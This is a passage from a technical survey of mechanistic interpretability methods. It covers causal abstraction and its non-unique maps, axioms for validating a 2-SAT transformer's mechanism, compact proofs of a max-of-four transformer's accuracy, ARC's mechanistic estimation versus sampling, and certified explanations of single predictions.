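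Causal abstraction already includes these requirements, since it gives each variable its own coordinates and tests the effect of changing that variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger version of the argument. However, the theorem applies only to networks that solve the task. For a network that sorts lists, it makes the choice between sorting algorithms arbitrary, but it does not imply that the network also plays chess.

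Geiger and colleagues give an example of a match that seems wrong. An algorithm compares the objects within each of two pairs, stores the results as B₁ and B₂, and outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree. Another system stores the result for the first pair as D₁, but computes the final answer, D₂, from all four objects in one step. We can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ agree, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the system under this map.

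But the corresponding interventions are strange. To set B₁ to "different", an experimenter must set D₁ to "different" and also rewrite the mechanism for D₂ so that it gives the opposite of whether the second pair matches. It seems odd to say that the original system compares the second pair as a separate step.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. This restriction blocks the lookup table for XOR, and it worked in the experiment with And-Or and And-Or-And. Geiger and colleagues add that a later part of a network can easily use information in linear form, so a linear map is more likely to reflect how the network itself works.

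However, a search restricted to linear representations can miss real variables. For example, small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store symbols non-linearly, with the size of the activations indicating a symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, but researchers have mostly looked for linear ones.

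Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect. A map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, which makes gender seem to control the verb.

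Suppose the model writes "are" if an activation n is positive and "is" otherwise. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1. The extra neuron g is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Turning the coordinates by 45 degrees gives two new ones, proportional to n + g and n − g:

| State | n | g | n + g | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 | is |
| "The woman" | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 | is |
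| "The man", with n + g from "the woman" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | are |
| "The woman", with n + g from "the man" | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | is |

Both swaps are consistent with the false algorithm that men take "is" and women take "are". Ordinary runs reveal the mistake here, because the model writes "is" for "the woman". This example is invented, but Sutter, Yao and their colleagues found such effects in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high accuracy under swaps is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Their diagnosis requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model's normal operation, which they admit is hard to define.

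Tighter restrictions are possible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations with linear maps that cannot increase the overall magnitude of the activations. It also notes that more than one abstraction map can relate the same two models. Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, much as Jenner wanted abstraction maps to be simple to describe or compute. But there is no agreed way to weigh the two, and researchers who use probes have debated the same trade-off for years without settling it. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in comparisons between networks and human behaviour. More flexible fitting, even with linear probes, improved predictions but made it harder to tell rival models apart.

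Restricting the map therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it requires a researcher to justify an assumption about how the network stores information. The interchange test cannot fully justify this assumption because the test relies on it. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear maps in Pythia because the scores of these maps followed the model's ability, but they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument.

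### Requiring success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice of map should depend on what an explanation is for, and that a main purpose is to predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the two results. If the child uses a general algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. This prediction depends on arrows engaging the same internal variable as faces. A lookup table learned from shapes and faces has no entry for arrows, so it does not support this prediction.

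The experiment with separate sets of names supports this reply, because it distinguished the trained model from the one with random weights. Wu and colleagues' control network for the price task likewise lost its apparent structure under new conditions. In both cases, testing on new kinds of input exposed a false match without any assumption that the network stores information linearly.

This does not always work. In the experiment with And-Or and And-Or-And, the test swaps used newly generated lists of random numbers, but both algorithms passed with non-linear maps. The new lists came from the same distribution as the training lists, so a greater change might have separated the algorithms. Researchers have to decide which changes to test, and that decision is easier to defend than a limit on maps because they can base it on the inputs for which they want to use the explanation. However,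 no finite set of tests can show that a map works for every input.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Researchers could likewise accept every explanation that helps them predict or control a network. Preferring the smallest circuit would not always select a single explanation, since several in the experiments were equally simple. One extra neuron also seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

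Geiger and colleagues see a positive result in the theorem. Its proof describes how to change a network's activations so that the output follows any suitable algorithm, which gives an experimenter a way to control the network in familiar terms. But to build the lookup table, we had to know the required output of every swap in advance, and we could have imposed those outputs on the network directly. The map is useful for control only if it also works for swaps we didn't use to construct it.

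Having several explanations for the same network matters more for some uses than for others. To certify a property, researchers need only one abstraction that supports a valid proof, so the others do no harm. The amount of work still matters, since the lookup table for four inputs has 16 entries, while brute force would check only four cases. Flagging unusual outputs is more difficult, because an input might look normal under one explanation and anomalous under another. If both explanations score 100% on the trusted inputs, those scores give no reason to trust one over the other.

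## A transformer trained on logic puzzles, checked against axioms for abstraction

The interchange intervention test compares only outputs, so it can accept an algorithm whose intermediate steps differ from the network's. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) proposed conditions, which they call axioms, that also compare intermediate states. They based the axioms on abstract interpretation, the program analysis technique that one of Jenner's readers had recommended. A revised version, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and applies the axioms to two small networks.

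### Calculating with signs

Abstract interpretation runs a program on properties of numbers instead of on the numbers themselves. A simple version tracks only whether each number is negative, zero or positive. We can find the sign of (−3) × (−5) + 2 without calculating its value, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, and adding a positive number keeps it positive. The same reasoning works for this calculation with any three numbers that have the same signs.

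For (−3) × 5 + 20, the method has to answer "unknown". The product is negative, and the sum of a negative and a positive number can have any sign. The true value is 5, but the abstraction has discarded the sizes that would show this. As Cousot (2019), in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, explains, signs always settle a multiplication but only sometimes an addition. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give these rules for adding:

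| + | Negative | Zero | Positive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative** | Negative | Negative | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Zero** | Negative | Zero | Positive | Unknown |
| **Positive** | Unknown | Positive | Positive | Unknown |
| **Unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Once a number's sign is unknown, the sign of any sum that includes it is also unknown, though multiplying the number by zero still gives zero. The method also does not track how numbers are related. If x is positive, x − x is always 0, but the rule for subtracting one positive number from another gives "unknown".

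A more detailed abstraction can settle more cases. If one number lies between −5 and −1 and another between 10 and 20, their sum lies between 5 and 19 and must be positive. An abstraction that tracks only signs can still cover infinitely many runs. For example, a program that starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 1 never makes x negative, however often it repeats. A compiler could use such a fact to remove a check that a list position is not negative. If the sign is unknown, it keeps the check.

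Two functions connect the numbers with their signs. The abstraction function α turns a set of numbers into a property, so α({2, 7}) is "positive". The concretization function γ turns a property into the set of all numbers that have it. An abstract calculation is sound if the true result always belongs to γ(abstract result). The result "unknown" is always correct, because γ("unknown") contains every number.

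An abstraction can easily become unsound. Cousot gives an example from Michel Sintzoff, who counted zero as positive but kept the rule that a positive number times a negative one is negative. Under those rules, 0 × (−1) would be negative, but it is 0.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT problem consists of a list of clauses, each of which joins two conditions with "or". Each condition requires a variable to be true or requires it to be false. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If so, the formula is satisfiable. This one has three clauses:

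(x₀ or x₁) and (x₀ or not x₁) and (not x₀ or x₁)

| x₀ | x₁ | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | None |
| True | False | not x₀ or x₁ |
| False | True | x₀ or not x₁ |
| False | False | x₀ or x₁ |

The formula is satisfiable because setting both variables to true makes every clause true. A fourth clause, (not x₀ or not x₁), would exclude that assignment too and make the formula unsatisfiable.

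Palumbo and colleagues generated two million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. They found the correct answers with Z3, a standard solver. They trained a two-layer transformer on 60% of the formulas and tested it on the rest. The transformer reads a formula as a string of tokens that ends in a colon, then predicts "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. It answered 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

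The researchers examined the first layer's attention pattern, which shows how strongly each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. The second condition in each clause drew mainly on itself and the condition before it. Because the transformer reads from left to right, the second condition is the earliest token at which both halves of the clause are available. The second layer's attention focused on these same tokens. This suggested that the first layer stores each complete clause there and the second layer collects the clauses to reach an answer.

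Attention patterns could not show what the second layer does with the clauses. Palumbo and colleagues therefore used a program to learn decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, that describe the layer's behaviour. They concluded that the network uses this algorithm:

1. Parse the string into clauses.
2. Evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if an assignment works.

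There are faster ways to solve large 2-SAT problems than trying every assignment, but five variables have only 32 assignments, few enough for a small network to try them all.

### Four conditions on a description

The axioms compare a network with a description that has the same number of steps. Each step of the network might be a layer, and each step of the description is a short, human-readable program. After step i, the network's activations are sᵢ and the description's state is dᵢ. The description's rule for step i is hᵢ.

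Two functions translate between them. The abstraction map αᵢ turns activations into a state of the description, such as a list of clauses. In the other direction, γᵢ turns a state of the description into one particular list of activations, which the rest of the network can then process. In the table, restᵢ stands for all the network's steps after step i:

| Axiom | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
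| Prefix equivalence | The description, run from the start, reaches the same simplified state as the network | αᵢ(sᵢ) = dᵢ |
| Component equivalence | One step of the description, started from the network's own previous state, gives the right next state | αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing everything up to step i with the description leaves the network's output unchanged | restᵢ(γᵢ(dᵢ)) = output |
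| Component replaceability | Replacing only step i with the description leaves the network's output unchanged | restᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)))) = output |

For inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, each equation must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error. To estimate the error, researchers run the network and the description on a sample of inputs and count the failures, which they can do without knowing the correct answers.

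If no error is allowed, component equivalence is Jenner's consistency condition, except that each layer can have its own rule and abstraction map. Allowing error also makes the axioms different from abstract interpretation, where a result such as a sign can be vague but never wrong. A description that satisfies the axioms can be wrong on some inputs but must match exactly on the others.

The three-clause formula shows how the axioms differ. Suppose the network parses it correctly, but the description parses the first clause, (x₀ or x₁), as (x₀ or not x₁). The resulting formula is true when both variables are true or both are false, so the description lists two successful assignments after its second step, while the network has found only one.

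| Axiom | Step 1: parse | Step 2: evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Fails | Fails |
| Component equivalence | Fails | Holds |
| Prefix replaceability | Holds | Holds |
| Component replaceability | Holds | Holds |

Component equivalence holds at step 2 because the test gives the description the clauses that the network parsed, so it locates the mistake in step 1. Prefix equivalence shows that the mistake affects later states. The replaceability axioms do not detect the mistake because the answer is "satisfiable" with or without it. If the formula also contained (not x₀ or not x₁), the network would answer "unsatisfiable", but the misread version would still be satisfiable, with both variables false. Prefix replaceability would then fail at both steps, and component replaceability at step 1.

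The prefix axioms are necessary because small errors can add up. If every step of the description is right for a given input, so is the whole description. But if each of three steps fails on a different 1% of inputs, the final state can be wrong on 3%. With 50 such steps, it could be wrong on half of all inputs.

The replaceability axioms test whether a simplified state contains enough information. A probe might read the clauses from the first layer's activations even if the second layer also needs other information. When γ builds new activations from the clauses alone, that other information is lost, and the output may change. Causal scrubbing instead takes its replacement activations from other inputs.

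### Matching outputs and matching states

Palumbo and colleagues report evidence that their description of the 2-SAT network satisfies the axioms. They estimate ε for each axiom and attach a confidence interval to the estimate. The size of these errors matters because the axioms can rank descriptions differently from a comparison of outputs. Suppose researchers had a shorter and a longer description of a network, with these invented error rates:

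| Description | Error in outputs | Error in internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Longer | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The definition applies a single ε to all four axioms, so a description's accuracy depends on its worst error. The shorter description gives the wrong internal state for 30% of formulas, so the longer one is more accurate by this standard, though its ε is still at least 0.10. Comparing outputs alone would favor the shorter description, which fails on 1% of formulas instead of 2%.

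A description can have an error of this size in its states and still preserve the output almost every time, because the axioms require the whole state to match. If a state recorded the activity of 10 neurons, and the description were wrong about each neuron on a different 1% of formulas, the state would be wrong on 10% of formulas. Many of these mistakes may not affect the answer. For example, a formula that is true under several assignments is still satisfiable if the description overlooks one of them.

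Output errors also need a baseline. A solver such as Z3 is always right, so it would predict the 2-SAT network's answer on 99.76% of test formulas, an error of 0.0024. A description of the network therefore has little room to improve on an ordinary solver at predicting outputs, but it can explain the steps between input and output.

Only the axioms about states can test that account. Another way to solve 2-SAT is to follow chains of implications. For example, the clause (x₀ or x₁) means that if x₀ is false, x₁ must be true. A formula is unsatisfiable if such chains force some variable to be both true and false. For every formula, this method gives the same answer as trying all 32 assignments, so comparing outputs can't show which method the network uses. Their intermediate states differ because one method tracks successful assignments and the other tracks implications.

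### Modular addition and the problem of rounding

The other case study concerns modular addition (clock-face arithmetic), the task on which researchers have disagreed about the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Neel Nanda and colleagues had analysed a small transformer trained on this task and offered four kinds of evidence for their description of it. Palumbo and colleagues compared this evidence with their axioms and found that three kinds resembled component equivalence and the fourth component replaceability. None tested a prefix, so the original analysis had not checked whether errors accumulate over successive steps.

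This network is harder to assess because its intermediate states are continuous quantities, such as the cosine of an angle. Two cosines can be almost equal, whereas a clause is either right or wrong. One solution is to round both cosines before comparing them.

But rounding can turn a tiny difference into a mismatch. To one decimal place, 0.449 rounds to 0.4 and 0.451 rounds to 0.5. If a state contains 50 numbers and each has an independent 10% chance of a mismatch like this, at least one will occur on more than 99% of inputs. Under the axioms, a near miss and a completely wrong value count as the same failure. The result therefore depends on how α groups similar values, which the researcher has to choose.

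### Samples, thresholds and unrestricted translations

The axioms don't specify what value of ε is acceptable. An error of 0.10 might be tolerable for a general account of how a network works but not for explaining a particular output. The error rate also depends on the chosen distribution, so a rate measured on random formulas may not apply to formulas designed to be difficult.

Palumbo and colleagues set aside 80,000 formulas for testing their analysis, so chance would typically move an estimated average of 0.10 by only about 0.001. But up to 10²⁰ different strings have the right form, and the description could fail badly on a rare type that the sample doesn't include. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that even tiny changes to an input could break the agreement between an image network and a circuit checked only on samples. They used verification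 software to find circuits that provably agree with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

A larger gap is that the four axioms don't limit how much computation α and γ can do. A description could solve the entire formula in its first step and then pass the answer along unchanged. α could take the network's activations at any step, run the rest of the network and return its answer. γ could map "satisfiable" to the activations from one formula that the network classifies as satisfiable, and likewise for "unsatisfiable". This description would satisfy all four axioms whenever the solver and the network give the same answer. Its error would be about 0.0024, even though it contains no information about the network's steps.

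This is the black-box abstraction again, and it passes for the same reason as in Jenner's theory. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and compare α to a probe, which is normally much simpler than the rest of a network. A limit on the complexity of α and γ would exclude the black box. Palumbo and colleagues also regard what people can understand as subjective, and their axioms don't define it, so a huge decision tree could pass as easily as a short rule.

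The axioms also don't help researchers find a description to check. In the 2-SAT study, researchers inspected the attention patterns and worked out that the first layer parses clauses. They used software to learn the decision trees for the second layer, but only after deciding what the trees should describe. This was feasible for a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 15 tokens and one well-defined task. Alpaca, the language model in the price experiment, has 32 layers and handles ordinary text, for which nobody has a complete list of candidate concepts. Checking a finished description of such a model would still be fairly easy, since it mainly requires running the model many times, but someone would first have to write a description of every layer.

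## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from its mechanism

A proof covers every input, unlike the sampled checks of the 2-SAT network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether understanding a network's mechanism makes such proofs shorter, as Jenner's conjecture about short proofs would suggest. They used 102 proof strategies, which relied on different amounts of knowledge about how the networks work, to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers.

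### The cost of a proof and the tightness of its bound

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program takes the weights of any network of this design and returns a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one network. If the program returns 0.95, the network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly.

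The mathematical argument is short compared with the record of the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. They measured the bound's tightness by dividing the certified accuracy by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 needs no arithmetic and gives a valid bound for every network, but the bound is useless. Brute force gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. The strategies between these extremes save work by covering many inputs with one check, and they treat any unsettled input as an error.

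### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ordinary neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers also checked their technique on another 604 models, which read sequences of various lengths.

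With four input numbers, brute force has to check 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which takes about 140 trillion operations. Each additional input multiplies the number of sequences by 64, so ten inputs would give about 10¹⁸. Gross and colleagues could feasibly run the brute-force proof only up to four inputs.

The network's answer depends on three components:

- **Attention** determines how much weight the head gives to each number in the sequence.
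- **Copying** determines how each of these numbers changes the scores of the 64 possible answers.
- **The direct path** lets the last number affect the scores without passing through the head.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. When a number increases by 1, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4. On the sequence (7, 41, 40, 12), the head would give about 77% of its attention to 41, 23% to 40 and almost none to the others. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect. Removing the part of attention that depends on position left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

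Copying is less reliable for numbers up to about 6. This rarely matters, because only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

### Checking three numbers at a time

The first shortcut uses the separation into components and the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. Consider the sequence (12, 30, 50, 20). The network is right if the score for 50 is higher than the score for every other answer. Suppose that 50 and 20 together give the answer 50 a lead of 10 over some rival, that each 12 reduces the lead by 3, and that each 30 reduces it by 4:

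| Sequence | Lead of the answer 50 |
|---|---|
| 12, 12, 50, 20 | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 |
| 30, 30, 50, 20 | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 |
| 12, 30, 50, 20 | 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 |

The third lead is the average of the other two, so if the network is right on the first two sequences, it must also be right on the third. This example uses invented numbers and omits the division by total attention, which changes the size of a lead but not its sign. It also omits position, which the real proof handles by assuming the most harmful order.

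The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three, and only a few ways to repeat them within a sequence. The program can also calculate each component once and reuse it, so the whole proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force.

This proof certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%. It leaves about 790,000 sequences unsettled, although the typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Most of the gap comes from worst-case assumptions about sequences that the network handles correctly.

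### Using the attention pattern

To shorten the proof further, the program must use what attention does to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number 5 below the largest receives only about 1/480 as much attention, so its exact value hardly matters. The program can assume the worst about what the model would copy from such a number, and one check then covers all numbers far enough below the largest. Similarly, it can find the most harmful contribution any last number could make through the direct path, instead of checking each last number with each largest number.

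The resulting proof takes about 2.1 million operations but certifies an accuracy of only 70.2%. The bound loosens because the program takes the worst value for each component separately, and these values may come from different inputs. The same problem loosened the bound on Network A's output when we tracked only the range of each neuron.

Gross and colleagues recovered some of the loss by rearranging the terms before bounding them. Suppose a quantity f is 10 when y is odd and 0 when y is even, while a quantity g averages 0 when y is odd and 10 when y is even, and stays within 1 of that average. Their sum is never below 9. Minimising f and g separately gives a bound of only 0 + (−1) = −1, because f is smallest when y is even and g is smallest when y is odd. If we first move the averages of g into f, then f is always 10 and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9. Without this rearrangement,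 the certified accuracy falls to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

Another shortcut simplifies the table of attention scores, which has a row and a column for each of the 64 numbers. One pattern, in which the score depends only on the number the head attends to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The program can use this pattern alone and bound the error from ignoring the rest. It can treat the direct path similarly.

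| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate components and averaging | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the low attention to smaller numbers | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Also the main pattern in attention | 4.2 million | 67.5% |
| Also the main pattern in the direct path | 2.1 million | 61.0% |

The last two shortcuts save no work in networks this small. The program still has to multiply out the matrices responsible for copying. Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies numbers, but not how its weights produce the copy, and they suspect this is why they could not shorten that calculation.

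### Understanding, proof length and faithfulness

To measure how much understanding a proof uses, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions. A brute-force proof makes no assumptions, so it leaves about a billion numbers, 64 answer scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The proof that checks three numbers at a time leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. In general, proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained were shorter.

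This correlation is weaker evidence than one across 102 independent strategies would be, because a hundred of them are variants of one design, which the researchers derived from a single account of the mechanism. The comparison between networks is more informative because it keeps the strategy fixed. Networks in which the main attention pattern was more dominant had tighter bounds, and for the simplest way of bounding the error, this dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. A more faithful description therefore gave a better guarantee for the same amount of computation.

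The bound can also be used to test the description. Causal scrubbing measures average performance, so some errors can cancel out, whereas a compact proof in effect replaces the unexplained parts with the values that lower accuracy most. Because the argument holds for any weights, a false description can make the bound loose or the proof long, but it cannot make the guarantee false.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge mechanistic explanations from any source. It measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the proven bound and its simplicity by the compute needed to check the proof. It traces the method through two other papers, from 2024 and 2025. Someone still has to supply the explanation and turn it into a program, and the measure of simplicity doesn't count that work.

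Sampling works well if the aim is only to know a network's accuracy. With 10,000 random sequences, a researcher could estimate an accuracy of 99.92% to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence, which is far more precise than a lower bound of 95.3%. The proof's advantage is certainty, which matters most when testing every input would take too much compute. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not give qualitatively new insights about the networks.

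### How unexplained errors add up

A description of a mechanism usually leaves small errors that look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors unless it shows why that combination cannot occur. Suppose 10,000 components each have an error of at most 0.01. If all the errors have the same sign, they can add up to 100. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 1. Without a reason to rule out the worst case, the proof must use 100 even if the total measured in the network is close to 1.

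Gross and colleagues encountered this problem within a single attention head. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and simplifying the whole table introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the certified accuracy became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices first, but they were trying to avoid that computation.

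Deeper networks give errors more chances to grow, as in the earlier example of a network that doubles a number repeatedly. In a real network, most of this growth may never happen, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors stay small. If so, more interpretability research might not solve the problem. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest estimating what typically happens instead of guaranteeing what happens in the worst case.

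### Heuristic explanations and the comparison with sampling

ARC, which funded the compact-proofs project, has pursued this alternative. It wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, using assumptions that are reasonable but unproved. The most common assumption is that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. *Competing with sampling*, a paper from ARC, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to detect such an event, but about three million inputs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent, and an overlooked connection could make the estimate far too low.

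ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen inputs resemble those already seen. Suppose a network receives n bits, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it had checked, unless it also received an explanation of why the output is always 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The explanations could be as large as the network, and people don't have to be able to understand them.

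In 2025 ARC began judging mechanistic estimators against random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as such sampling if given a suitable explanation. An explanation could meet this standard trivially by containing the answer, much as an unrestricted abstraction map can contain an algorithm's answers. ARC therefore requires the estimator to handle many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

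One method, cumulant propagation, starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It represents the distribution by summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. For Network A, suppose x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

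1. The total x − y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
2. The rectifier turns this into an average of √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.564 for h₁.
3. By symmetry, h₂ has the same average, so the average output is 1.128.

This result is exact and requires no runs of the network. Sampling would need about 7,300 inputs for a typical error of 0.01. In deeper networks, the later totals are no longer exactly normal, and keeping more cumulants reduces the error but takes more computation.

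Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the main results in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They tested the method on networks of ordinary neurons with random weights and proved that, for a fixed depth and high enough precision, their best version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of the rectifier. Its guarantee is an average over random networks, so it does not certify the estimate for any particular one.

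The experiments used rectifiers and layers of 256 neurons. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of operations. With four, the factor was between about 10 and 100. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Comparing by number of operations somewhat favors the method, since ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it often took longer to run than sampling.

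The new method's advantage was clearest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's total exceeded a threshold, using as much computation as drawing about 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, and still beat every baseline at probabilities almost a hundred times lower. Rare events matter most for ARC's purpose, which is to detect dangerous behaviour that never appears in testing.

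ARC then opened a contest to improve the method, with $100,000 in prizes. Contestants could use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it. The first full phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. Among the entries that contestants had described publicly, methods based on carefully chosen samples led, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). The first version of this survey reported that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32.

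One team improved on that method by compressing the fourth-order cumulants, which cut the error by 77%. The improved method's error was still 7.94 times that of using evenly spread sample inputs on the same networks. On the contest's score, which combines error with the amount of computation used, the same team's best sampling entry did about 18 times better. That entry also used a calculation from the weights to correct its samples, which reduced the error by a further 17.6%. Knowing the weights therefore helped, but mainly as an addition to sampling. Many of the highest-scoring contestants published nothing, so the survey is not enough to determine which approach was best overall.

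Depth probably explains much of the difference from ARC's own results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error of the third-order method is at most proportional to (depth/width)³. The ratio of depth to width was 4/256 in their four-layer experiment and 32/256 in the contest, so the limit on the error would be 512 times higher in the contest. The second phase, which has a deadline of 17 October 2026 according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, so its ratio is 1/64, the same as in the four-layer experiment.

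Trained networks are a larger obstacle. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low orders would miss them. ARC hopes to follow the training process and record such structure as it forms. But in an overview of ARC's work in 2026, one of its researchers wrote that the group did not fully understand a single nontrivial example of this kind. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, reported mixed results from earlier experiments on small trained transformers. Methods that used the weights estimated the probability of rare outputs more accurately than plain sampling did, but less accurately than other methods that only ran the model.

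### Guarantees for a limited set of inputs

No existing method comes near a guarantee for every input to a large language model. Even short texts are too numerous to check one by one, and current models read very long ones. The shortcut that reduced sequences to three numbers works only with a single attention layer, and Gross and colleagues did not test networks with ordinary neurons. It is also unclear what to prove, because "never produces harmful text" has no agreed formal definition. Sceptics conclude that trying to prove such a guarantee will produce either a bound too loose to use or false confidence in a poor definition.

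Supporters of formal methods reply that a guarantee can be useful without covering everything. Software engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though they cannot prove that the browser will never crash. A comparable proof for a language model might show that it never produces a forbidden token on any prompt of a specified form, or that fixing a fault leaves all the other answers in a defined set unchanged. Engineers could check such claims by brute force on a small set of prompts, and an account of the mechanism would become valuable when the set is too large to check that way.

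This reply works best when something outside the model restricts its inputs. If a program fills in a fixed template and passes only the result to the model, a proof about that template covers every prompt the model will receive. In an open conversation, one unexpected word from a user can put the prompt outside the certified set. Restricting the inputs removes only part of the difficulty, because unexplained errors can still accumulate across layers even on a small set of inputs. Some researchers have narrowed the guarantee much further, to a single prediction and small changes to its input.

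## Certifying explanations of single predictions by merging neurons

A sufficient explanation of a prediction is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction under any permitted change to the other features. For an image, the features are usually its pixels. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, found such sets faster by checking them on an abstraction of the network, which they made by merging neurons.

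Their definition permits only small changes. For an image x and a radius ε, a set S of pixels is sufficient if the network gives x the same class as every image x′ that meets two conditions:

- x′ has the same values as x for all the pixels in S
- every other pixel of x′ differs from x by at most ε

The set of all pixels is always sufficient but explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if they remove any one pixel. The same input can have several minimal sets of different sizes, and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 form one and feature 1 alone forms another. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes an efficient exact method as unlikely for ordinary networks.

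### One proof for every pixel

The standard method starts with every pixel fixed. It frees one pixel at a time and uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to check whether the prediction could now change. If it could, the method fixes the pixel again. Otherwise, the pixel stays free. One pass over the image gives a minimal set of fixed pixels, because a pixel that was unsafe to free early on is still unsafe later, when more of the other pixels can vary.

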